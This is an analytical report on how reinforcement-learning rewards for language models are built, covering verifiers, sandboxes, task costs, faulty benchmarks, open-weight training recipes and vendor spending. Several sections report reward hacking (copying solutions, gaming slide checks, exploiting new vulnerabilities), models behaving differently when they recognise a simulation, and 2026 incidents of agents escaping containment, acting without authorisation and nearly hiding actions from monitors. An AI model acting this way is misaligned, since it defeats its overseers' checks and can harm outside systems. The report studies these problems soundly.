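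The prompts would have to suit both kinds of grading. A financial report would work, because a program can check the final figure while a grader judges the whole document. Professionals who had no part in the training, and did not know which copy wrote what, would then judge all the copies on new work that no program can check. The result could be expressed as a share:

share transferred = (verifier copy − original model) ÷ (grader copy − original model)

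For questions from many subjects, Yin and colleagues' figures give a share of (65.9 − 26.5) ÷ (73.7 − 26.5), or 0.83, on Arena-Hard and 0.71 on AlpacaEval 2. If the share for professional work were close to 1, developers would have little reason to leave closed verifiers, but if it were close to 0, they would need other signals for that work. If the random rewards also raised scores, the random-reward copy would have to replace the original model in the formula, because otherwise the share would include ability the original model already had. One base model would not be enough either, because Qwen and Gemma responded so differently to the same mathematics problems.

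## What keeps training inside sandboxes?

However well skills transfer, developers have practical reasons to train on tasks that a program can check. The most basic is what Wei calls the "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. In his view, a neural network learns most when training can make many updates that each carry a lot of information, and a task allows this if it meets five conditions. The table gives rough ratings, which are not Wei's, of three kinds of work on these conditions.

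| Condition | Unit test | Legal memo | Product launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, for the behaviour it tests | Partly: a citation is real or not, but lawyers disagree about advice | Partly: sales are a fact, but the target is a choice |
| Speed: a check takes seconds | Usually | With a model grader, not with a lawyer | No, it takes months |
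| Scalability: many checks can run at once | Yes | With a model grader, not with a lawyer | No, a company launches a product once |
| Low noise: the score follows quality closely | If the tests are thorough | Often not | No, rivals and luck affect sales |
| Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank | No, it gives a pass or a fail | Yes, with a rubric | Yes, in revenue |

A single unit test failure matters little because a developer can average pass-or-fail results over many examples. Ratings of a legal memo depend on the judge, since a model grader is much faster than a senior lawyer but less reliable.

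Wei points out that preparation can make a task easier to verify. Once someone has written an answer key or a thorough set of tests, checking each further attempt takes almost no work. A lawyer could prepare a rubric for a memo in the same way. Nobody can prepare an answer key for a product launch, because the information doesn't exist until customers respond. Wei's own example of a hard-to-verify task is a new diet, which takes years to test even though someone can propose it in moments.

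His evidence for the law is that AI has solved most benchmarks so far, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. Most solved benchmarks would therefore be easy to verify even if the law were wrong. He doesn't measure the proportionality, so it is best read as a rule of thumb.

### Resets, copies and protection from harm

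Besides providing a score, a sandbox lets developers repeat a task under the same conditions, run many copies at once and avoid real losses from mistakes. Suppose an agent is learning to order groceries on a copy of a delivery website. Software can restore the same stock, prices and account before every rollout, which makes it fair to compare the rollouts. According to Kourabi and Patel, developers such as the company behind the Kimi models can run more than 10,000 instances at once. If the agent orders too much milk, nobody has to pay for it.

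If an agent trained on a real shopping website, each order would change the stock for the next rollout, and the site's owner might object. Barber and Denain note that Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocked most AI agents from its site. Google has also made it harder for others to build replicas of products such as Gmail by tightening the limits on automated data collection from them.

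### What a task costs

Several people told Barber and Denain that a training task usually costs between 200 and 2,000 dollars. An especially complex software task can cost 20,000, but this is rare. A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much.

The simulated application costs extra. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service. Cheap copies can be useless for training. One laboratory researcher complained that many people have a model throw together a buggy website.

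However, one replica of an application can support hundreds of tasks, and developers can reuse it for later models. A $300,000 replica used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop ChatGPT Agent.

The computing power spent on a task can cost more than the task itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the amount for a typical task about a year ahead:

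compute per task = tokens per rollout × price per token × rollouts per run × number of runs

They assumed 500,000 tokens per rollout, at the $15 per million that xAI charged for Grok 4 output. One rollout then costs $7.50, a group of 64 costs $480, and using the same task in five training runs costs $2,400. With the 100,000 tokens per rollout they considered typical in August 2025, the total would have been $480.

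Erdil and colleagues argue that buying cheap tasks is a false economy when each one uses so much computing power. In an invented example, a developer buys 1,000 tasks at 100 dollars each, and half turn out to be useless. With 2,400 dollars of compute per task, the total cost is 2.5 million dollars, or 5,000 for each useful task. If the tasks cost 1,000 dollars each and only a tenth are useless, the total rises to 3.4 million, but the cost per useful task falls to about 3,800. Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task when training their flagship models.

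The three work at Mechanize, a start-up that sells such tasks, and would profit if developers agreed with them. Their estimate is also sensitive to its assumptions. They attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's report gives 16 rollouts per question for R1-Zero. Using 16 would reduce the 2,400 dollars to 600. They use the retail price of tokens because a developer could sell the same computing power to customers, but the true cost is lower if the developer could not sell all that computing power at that price.

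Mechanize's own staff have since described a market that fits poorly with the prediction of several thousand dollars per task. In the company's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a 2026 conversation, the engineer Stephen Yang said that laboratories want cheaper RL environments in very large quantities and pay more per task for the tests they use to evaluate models. Erdil, the chief technology officer, added that a typical run uses each task only a couple of times, so it uses fairly little compute on any one task. Most prices in Barber and Denain's interviews were also below the predicted figure.

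Reuse makes even expensive sandbox tasks cheap compared with real outcomes. A $2,000 task that serves 64 rollouts in each of five runs costs $6.25 per rollout, excluding computing power. A biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each time it is run.

### Tests that reject correct work

Many coding tasks come from the public history of open-source software. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that filtered 450,000 proposed code changes down to 21,336 tasks. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the human programmer's fix and every test that had failed passed after it. This confirms that the tests accept one correct solution, but not that they accept others.

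OpenAI investigated this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks that developers had widely used to measure progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4 per cent).

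In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct program that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify. The audit found 82 faulty problems, which is 59.4 per cent of those audited and about 16 per cent of the full benchmark. The rate is probably much lower among the 362 unaudited problems, because o3 solved those consistently.

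OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the public tasks, while human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit that found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. The two results are compatible, since OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too easy to pass.

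By then, the best model passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. On some of those, an incomplete fix would have passed. On others, the model may have reproduced the original solution from its training data. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce solutions or exact wording from some SWE-bench Verified problems, which suggests that those problems were in the models' training data.

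The damage a faulty test does in training depends on the fault. If the test rejects every correct solution, all the rollouts fail and the developer has wasted the computing power. If only one rollout in 64 guesses the function name that the test expects, training strongly reinforces that lucky guess. If the test covers only half the job, training reinforces solutions that leave the rest undone.

OpenAI's audits covered benchmarks, not its private training tasks. But if laboratories pay less for training tasks than for evaluation tasks, as Yang said, there is little reason to expect the training tasks to have fewer faults.

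Even a perfectly objective check can miss most of what matters. Mechanize gives models 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, an old handheld games console. The same game and button presses should always produce the same images, so a program can compare every frame with a correct version. When models test their own work, they usually start the games but don't play them, so the programs they write start games well but perform badly during play.

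Erdil said that human developers find the rarest faults in such software through bug reports from a large community of users. This is an argument for adding users' experience to closed verifiers, because a test author cannot anticipate everything that users will do, such as accidentally pasting a whole document into a password box.

### Cheating and fake environments

Models also find ways to pass a test without doing the work. A model may search for a published solution, or look at later versions of the code where a programmer has already fixed the bug. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to this kind of reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task. One founder said preventing it takes many rounds of revision. Reward hacking remained a top concern even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

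SWE-bench Pro had the same weakness. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Federico Cassano, who led the research on Cursor's Composer 2, described another problem in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*: a model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulation. It then behaves differently than it does in the product and tries tricks that might earn a higher reward. Cursor therefore makes its training environments as similar as possible to a user's computer.

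Cassano gave no example and did not say how often this happens, so his remark is weak evidence about other models. If the problem is common, developers will have to pay for more realistic simulations. It would also make safety tests less reliable, because a model that behaves well in an environment it recognises as fake might not behave well in the product. Training on live use avoids this problem but risks harming real people.

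### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

That risk materialised in 2026, when agents reached real systems from environments meant to contain them. In July, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, an OpenAI model in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Anthropic also reported that its Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real websites during evaluations. Both companies stopped some of their work as a result.

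| Work affected | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use internet tools | July | Resumed case by case under new controls |
| RL on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment | Announced 18 August | Pause lasted two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned frontier RL run | On hold on 18 August | Restarted on 28 August |
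| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | Announced 31 August | Pause lasted several weeks |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | From 20 September | RL resumed on 1 October |
| Live internet access in Anthropic's internal evaluations | Announced 9 October | Restricted until safeguards prove reliable |

The first three entries come mainly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the restart date comes from the company's September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

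The shorthand "deployment-focused RL" for OpenAI's August pause is misleading. OpenAI wrote that it had paused RL "on our latest models intended for deployment", meaning models it planned to release. It did not say that their rewards came from deployment. OpenAI used the two-week pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and did not mention learning from customers. The pause is therefore not evidence that OpenAI trains its models on deployment data.

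OpenAI said the new security standards had imposed large costs and delays on its research. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use. On Mechanize's estimate of 2,400 dollars per task, that is about 480 dollars more. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

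The September incident showed that such a rule can fail. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown did not work as expected, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted frontier training for 11 days.

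### Rules for live internet access

OpenAI now trains all its frontier models without live internet access. In a 23 October statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026), the company said it had built an "offline world" for them, a stored copy of part of the web in which models can still learn to search, browse and use applications. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that a live connection helps to teach web skills but also lets a capable, misaligned agent affect systems outside the company's control.

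The offline world makes training less open than before. A model can learn to find a hotel's cancellation policy in a stored page, but it can't ask the hotel a question. Websites that change after OpenAI stores them will also differ from what the model learned.

The isolation isn't complete. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI kept connections to some services for measurement, logging and authentication. When it had its own agents look for vulnerabilities, they found some in almost every service. The company says it has since fixed the software and tightened the network restrictions. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* adds that the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens, and that OpenAI doesn't consider complete isolation feasible for now.

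The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses in production, but they had not verified this.

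OpenAI also uses safety cases, a practice from safety-critical industries, to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI prepares its safety cases before deployment and includes the results of large-scale attempts to break out of the training environment.

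OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) keeps the ban on live internet access during frontier training. It divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, so OpenAI still decides for itself whether its argument is good enough.

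Anthropic's October restriction on internet access applied to evaluations, not training. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others. It also said it was removing or fixing training environments that had rewarded models for getting around restrictions on their tools. Such an environment can teach a model the behaviour that containment is meant to stop, even if the model never leaves the sandbox.

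OpenAI's ban limits where a model can act during training, but it leaves open most choices about how the model's work is scored. A model grader can still score a legal memo inside the sandbox, and a developer can still train a grader on customers' reactions to an earlier product. The ban does exclude rewards that require a frontier model in training to act on live websites. A laboratory experiment would need its own connection to the training system, which would also have to be secured. OpenAI describes the ban as temporary, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not said what improvements would justify lifting it.

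## Which rewards do published training recipes use?

OpenAI has disclosed where its models act during training but little about how it scores them. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, describe their rewards in technical reports. Across four families of these reports, the rewards grew more varied between January 2025 and autumn 2026. The developers still use programs to check work where they can, and DeepSeek now uses model graders instead of the older reward models trained on human preferences. None of the recipes below uses live outcomes as its main reward.

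### From fixed rules to mixed rewards

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, has the simplest recipe. Fixed rules rewarded a correct final answer and the required format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, quotes DeepSeek as saying it avoided a learned reward model because it had found that one "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. DeepSeek had also tried grading each step of the reasoning, but gave up because steps are hard to define and to check for correctness, and the grader would need retraining.

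These objections concerned reasoning tasks. DeepSeek still mixed several kinds of reward in the full R1 model, and other developers still used model graders for open-ended work. In July 2025, *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, combined verifiable rewards with a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model grades its own output so that training can include tasks with no checkable answer. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) added reinforcement learning on text and images together.

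NVIDIA has published several training recipes for its Nemotron models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a switch from training on different tasks in separate stages to training on all of them at once. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from April, kept software engineering separate because its slow rollouts would hold up the shorter ones. Its main stage used verifiable rewards in many environments, the next covered software engineering, and the last used human feedback to improve instruction-following and conversation quality. By October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) had merged verifiable rewards and human feedback into one stage, in which the software sends each sample to the verifier or reward model for its environment.

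DeepSeek, by contrast, used a mixed reinforcement-learning stage for V3.2 in December 2025 but dropped it for V4 in April 2026. Developers therefore disagree about how to combine rewards, even though they list similar ones.

| Model | Date | Closed verifiers score | Model graders score | User or real-world element | Stated share or scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | Reasoning answers and format | Nothing | None | Rules supply the whole reward |
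| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Tasks with checkable results | Open-ended tasks, with the model as its own grader | "Real and synthetic environments" | – |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Code tests, slide layout and some reasoning | Some reasoning and general tasks | Human-written answers as a guide to style | Four reasoning domains, roughly balanced |
| Nemotron 3 Super | April 2026 | Many environments, including software | Quality of conversation | Human preferences | Verifiable rewards are the "primary" stage |
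| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | Easy-to-verify tasks | Hard-to-verify tasks, with the model as its own grader | A small set of human annotations | More than ten specialist models |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | October 2026 | Samples sent to a verifier | Samples sent to a reward model | Human preferences; company filings as task material | – |

The four families are only a sample. Alibaba's Qwen, MiniMax and Xiaomi's MiMo models are also open-weight, and their recipes may differ.

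### GLM-5: one stage after another

*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, gives one of the more detailed accounts of a training recipe. After learning from example answers, the 744-billion-parameter model goes through three stages of reinforcement learning and a final stage that restores skills lost in earlier stages.

The first stage trains reasoning in mathematics, science, code and problems that need tools. Zhipu keeps mathematics and science problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solves but a stronger model can. Each problem gets 32 rollouts, and a judge model or an evaluation system chosen for that type of problem marks each rollout right or wrong.

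The second stage trains agents. Zhipu built over 10,000 software environments from real bug reports and code changes, covering nine programming languages. The reward depends on whether the agent's code passes tests that failed before the human programmer's fix, and whether other tests keep passing. The stage also includes thousands of terminal tasks, and search questions whose answers are spread over several web pages. To keep the search questions hard, Zhipu discards any that a model without tools answers correctly at least once in eight attempts.

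To limit stale data, Zhipu discards rollouts that started too many model updates ago. It also removes rollouts in which the environment crashed for reasons unrelated to the model, because counting those crashes as failures would penalise good work. If more than half of a group's rollouts remain, Zhipu fills the gaps with copies of the valid ones. Otherwise it drops the whole group.

The third stage covers writing, translation, role-play and general questions, and combines rewards from fixed rules, a reward model that outputs a score, and a language model that writes out an evaluation. The rules are precise but apply only to what a rule can express. The reward model's scores vary less than the language model's evaluations but are easier to exploit. Zhipu also uses answers written by human experts, because models trained only on other models' writing tend to become wordy and formulaic.

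Each stage can damage what the previous ones taught. Zhipu therefore finishes with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes answers and learns from how earlier versions of itself would have continued them. The training signal for each token is:

signal = ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60 per cent and the student gives it 20 per cent, the signal is +1.10 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 10 per cent and the student 50 per cent, the signal is −1.61 and training makes it less likely. This stage uses no verifier or grader, and it needs only one rollout per prompt because training no longer compares the model's attempts with each other.

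### DeepSeek-V4: specialists and a model that grades itself

*DeepSeek V4* describes a recipe that first trains a separate specialist model for each field. DeepSeek makes each specialist by fine-tuning a copy of the model and then applying reinforcement learning with prompts and rewards for that field. It also trains versions with different length penalties, so that users can choose how long the finished model reasons.

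Rules or test cases supply the reward when an answer is easy to verify. For harder cases, DeepSeek writes rubrics and, unusually, has the model being trained apply them, so reinforcement learning improves the model's judgement along with its answers. DeepSeek says this makes the scoring "highly robust" and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, but its description of the method includes no figures to support either claim.

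DeepSeek's recipe calls for caution because its grading standard can change during training, whereas Motwani and colleagues kept the standard fixed in their fiction experiments by using a frozen copy of the model as the grader. If DeepSeek's model learns to associate a confident tone with good legal advice, it may both write that way and give such answers higher rewards. The rubrics and human annotations should limit this, but how well they do so depends on details such as how often people check the model's grades.

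DeepSeek then distils more than ten specialists into one model. This student model writes its own answers and learns from the relevant specialist, such as the mathematics expert for a mathematics problem. Unlike Zhipu, DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not just the token the student chose. This takes more computing power but gives a less noisy signal. DeepSeek believes distillation avoids the loss of ability that often comes from mixing many tasks in one reinforcement-learning run.

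DeepSeek's use of a model grader is a smaller change from its January 2025 position than it appears. V4 still uses rules and tests for easily checked tasks, so DeepSeek has not retreated from closed verifiers. For open-ended work, it has replaced the conventional reward model, which is trained on large numbers of human preferences, with a grader that relies on written criteria and the model's own judgement.

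### When "verifiable" covers a model's opinion

The labels in these reports don't reliably show what does the judging. GLM-5's reasoning stage uses judge models for some problems, even though reasoning tasks such as mathematics and science are the usual examples of checkable work. The term "judge model" also doesn't specify whether the model is given a reference answer, which would make it close to a closed verifier.

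*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" even more broadly, for one stage that covers office work, safety and chat as well as mathematics and code. Programs can't judge everything that matters in a chat reply, so counting everything under this label as closed-verifier training could overstate how much of the training relies on programs.

Programs supply much of the reward for GLM-5's slide-making task, although an attractive presentation might seem a matter of taste. They check spacing, colour and fonts in the slide's code, measure each element once the slide is on screen, and look for unusual areas of white space. After this training and further filtering, the share of pages with the correct 16:9 proportions rose from 40 to 92 per cent. Human evaluators preferred GLM-5's slides to those of the earlier GLM-4.5 in 67.5 per cent of comparisons.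 The two models differ in many other ways, so the slide rewards may account for only part of that preference.

Other tasks use real material but are not open-world. Nemotron 3.5's finance environment contains official filings by S&P 500 companies. One model writes questions in the style of a financial analyst, and repeated votes help to check the answers. The agent never makes an investment and waits for the result. Similarly, GLM-5 trains on "real-world" bugs from actual projects, but the tests run in a sandbox. The "real" environments in *Kimi K2* could also be real software running in isolation.

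### Reward hacking in the published recipes

DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for fear that its model would exploit them, but models can exploit programmed checks too. GLM-5 learned to pass the slide checks without making better slides, using tricks such as cutting off text that was too long or manipulating the spacing. Zhipu fixed the software that displays the slides so that these tricks no longer worked.

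DeepSeek had similar trouble with V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026. According to TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, the technical report describes agents that occasionally used newly published security vulnerabilities during training. Even a closed environment therefore needs maintenance, because its software may not stay secure.

One response is to punish the means as well as reward the result. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) gives a formula for agents that use office tools and similar software. The usual reward is the share of required criteria that the agent meets, with a deduction for forbidden content. If the agent makes a forbidden change, or causes a side effect that nobody requested, the reward becomes:

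reward = 0.25 × share of criteria met − 0.25

An agent that meets all of a job's criteria but also sends an unrequested email earns 0, and one that meets half of them and sends the email earns −0.125. An agent that meets only a tenth of the criteria but takes no unrequested action earns 0.10. Trying to reach the software behind the environment, or to slip in instructions, always earns −0.25.

This addresses the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some training, but only if the checks detect the side effect. An agent that causes a side effect outside the area the checks cover would still receive the full reward.

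### More kinds of reward, but in unknown proportions

The series is good evidence that developers have more ways of producing a reward than they did in early 2025, even allowing for their habit of publicising what is new. R1-Zero, released at that time, learned from two simple rules. The 2026 recipes include code tests, reference answers, layout measurements, rubrics, learned preferences and penalties for side effects.

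It is hard to tell how much each type of reward matters because, apart from R1-Zero, none of these descriptions gives the share of tasks or computing power that went to model graders. A developer could say it combines rules with rubrics whether it uses a model grader for 5 per cent of its tasks or 60 per cent. GLM-5's statement that four reasoning domains were roughly balanced is unusually specific, but it covers only one of three stages and doesn't separate tasks graded by judge models from those graded by programs.

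Even the percentage of tasks scored by each kind of reward could be misleading, because tasks differ in length. Suppose a run has 90 chat tasks of 2,000 tokens each, scored by model graders, and 10 coding tasks of 200,000 tokens each, scored by other means. Model graders would score 90 per cent of the tasks but only 8 per cent of the tokens. Rollouts also differ in length, so counting them has the same problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3 Super trained on 1.2 million rollouts in 21 environment configurations. That is less than a quarter of R1-Zero's 5.3 million, but an agent's rollout can be far longer than the answer to a mathematics problem.

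A reward's share of the computing power does not show how much of the improvement it caused. To measure that, a developer would have to leave out one reward at a time and train again, which is expensive for a large model. Published comparisons usually test something else. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA compared training on verifiable rewards with more training on example answers. The version trained on verifiable rewards matched or beat the other in every field tested, which is evidence that reinforcement learning helped. But the comparison does not show which environments were responsible, or whether a model grader would have helped more.

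*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) comes closer, reporting a result for one environment. Training with a simulated tool server raised the model's score on MCP-Atlas, a test of using software tools, from 48 to about 56. Further training improved the answers without raising the official score. MCP-Atlas scores each answer on several claims and passes it only if the average reaches 0.75, so an improvement from 0.4 to 0.7 on a task would not change the official score. A developer who looked only at that score would conclude that the reward had stopped working.

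Distillation makes the proportions even harder to determine. DeepSeek-V4 uses rewards to train specialist models, then distills those specialists into the final model. A reward that used little compute could still have a large effect if its specialist had a high weight in the distillation. Those weights can't be inferred from the number of specialists.

### Live outcomes appear in tests, not as the main reward

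Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5, does measure something like a year's profit. On Vending-Bench 2, a model manages a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is the money left at the end. GLM-5 finished with 4,432 dollars, compared with 2,377 for GLM-4.7. Zhipu presents this figure as a test result, not a reward. It also reports the model's position on LMArena, where people compare answers from different models, but this ranking of the finished model doesn't show that people's votes were used to train it.

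Human preferences are the most open signal in several of these recipes, but they usually reach the model through a reward model inside the sandbox, as they did for GPT-3 in 2022. Cursor's Composer is an exception because Cursor turns customers' reactions directly into rewards, though it also uses a growing number of synthetic tasks.

Some wording suggests more contact with the outside world than there is. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the July 2026 report on Moonshot's largest model counts reinforcement learning as "post-deployment compute", along with the compute used to answer questions and run agents. The phrase describes how Moonshot divides its computing budget and is not by itself evidence that Kimi K3 learns from its customers. In its announcement of V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) credits part of the improvement to "larger-scale RL post-training", a phrase that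 could mean more tasks, longer rollouts or more updates with the same rewards.

### Closed models and the frontier

Closed laboratories disclose far less. The system cards they publish with new models deal mainly with abilities and risks, and the most useful remarks about rewards have come from accounts of things that went wrong. OpenAI, for example, described the user ratings in GPT-4o's rewards, and Anthropic mentioned environments that had rewarded models for getting around restrictions. These remarks show that particular rewards existed, but not how common they were. The lack of disclosure isn't evidence for or against a shift to open-world signals, because a company has commercial reasons to keep a successful reward secret whether it comes from a unit test, a grader or customers.

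Open-weight recipes might substitute for the missing information if their developers were close behind the best models. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports that DeepSeek placed V4 "3 to 6 months behind" those models, though ChinaTalk thought the gap felt larger. The gap also varies by task. In DeepSeek's figures, which TNW had not verified, V4.1-Flash scored 88.1 on the security test CyberGym, higher than every rival with a listed score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, it scored 36.8, while Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3.

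A lag of a few months in ability doesn't mean that open-weight developers use the frontier recipe of a few months ago. Different rewards can produce similar test scores, and a developer can catch up partly by learning from stronger models. Zhipu did this when it selected problems for GLM-5, using models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro to find out which hard problems were solvable. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from, so its recipe may have to differ.

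The comparison is weakest for signals from users. A company that releases its weights can't observe how the copies other people run perform, although it may learn from its own app. If developers are moving towards training on users' behaviour, the companies with the most users are likely to do it first, and those companies publish the least about their rewards.

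## What does spending on experts and environments show?

The largest laboratories publish little about their rewards, but they buy a lot of training material from outside companies, and some of those companies' finances have become public. The laboratories' spending on experts and RL environments has grown very quickly since 2025. This growth is good evidence that they are training models on more kinds of professional work, but it is weak evidence about who or what judges that work, because the same companies sell material for both unit tests and model graders.

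### What the vendors sell

The best-documented vendor is Mercor, a San Francisco company that began as a hiring platform and now pays professionals such as lawyers and doctors to help train AI models. Its competitors include Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake. According to Barber and Denain, such vendors used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now sell environments as well. One founder told them that vendors are attractive mainly because "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a lab could hire.

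The experts' work can support quite different kinds of training:

| What the expert produces | How a laboratory can use it | What it implies about the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking of two answers | To train a reward model | Open-ended judgement |
| A rubric | As instructions for a model grader | Usually open-ended judgement |
| A reference answer | To compare with the model's answer | Closed verifier, if a program compares them |
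| A test | To run on the model's work | Closed verifier |
| A simulated office | As a place for the model to practise | Sandbox, with any kind of judge |
| A worked solution | As an example to imitate | No reward needed |

One product often combines several of these. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a November 2026 investigation, describes a vendor that sells a copy of PowerPoint with a slide-judging rubric that consultants and designers help write. For coding environments, vendors buy companies' code repositories, whose old bugs and fixes can serve as tasks.

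In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's CEO, Brendan Foody, divides an environment into worlds, apps and tasks. In a legal environment, the world might be an invented dispute with its contracts and emails, the apps might be the software for reading and editing them, and one task might be writing a memo about a single clause. A lawyer would probably have to write the memo's rubric, while engineers could build most of the software.

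### Gross and net revenue

Mercor had gross revenue of 614 million dollars in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 per cent of that, or 559 million dollars, came from companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

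The Information compares Mercor's revenue of 614 million dollars in the first half of 2026 with the whole of 2025 and gives an increase of 70 per cent, which implies revenue of about 361 million for 2025. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, presents the 70 per cent as growth since the first half of 2025. That can't be right, because Mercor would then have earned 361 million in those six months, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that its annualised revenue was only 100 million in March 2025 and a little over 450 million that September. Mercor's average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 3.4 times its 2025 average, so its revenue grew much faster than 70 per cent a year.

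Annualised revenue, or run rate, is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Mercor's reached 2 billion dollars in June 2026, according to 茄子, which means about 167 million that month. The company told investors it expected 2.8 billion by the end of the year. It seems to have passed that figure early, since NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) quotes a 10 November post by Foody giving a run rate of 3 billion, and reports gross sales of 250 million in the latest month. One unusually large order can inflate a run rate, so the half-year total is safer to rely on.

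All these figures are gross revenue, which includes the money Mercor passes on to its experts. Net revenue excludes that money. According to 茄子, Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, so it kept roughly 205 million of the 614 million. Its gross margin, the share left after direct costs, rose from about 27 per cent in 2025 to 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

Mercor engineers Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026) give a roughly similar figure in *When you go from $2 million a month*. They wrote in May that the company paid over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 active contractors, or about $730 million a year, and that the run rate had passed $1 billion earlier in the year.

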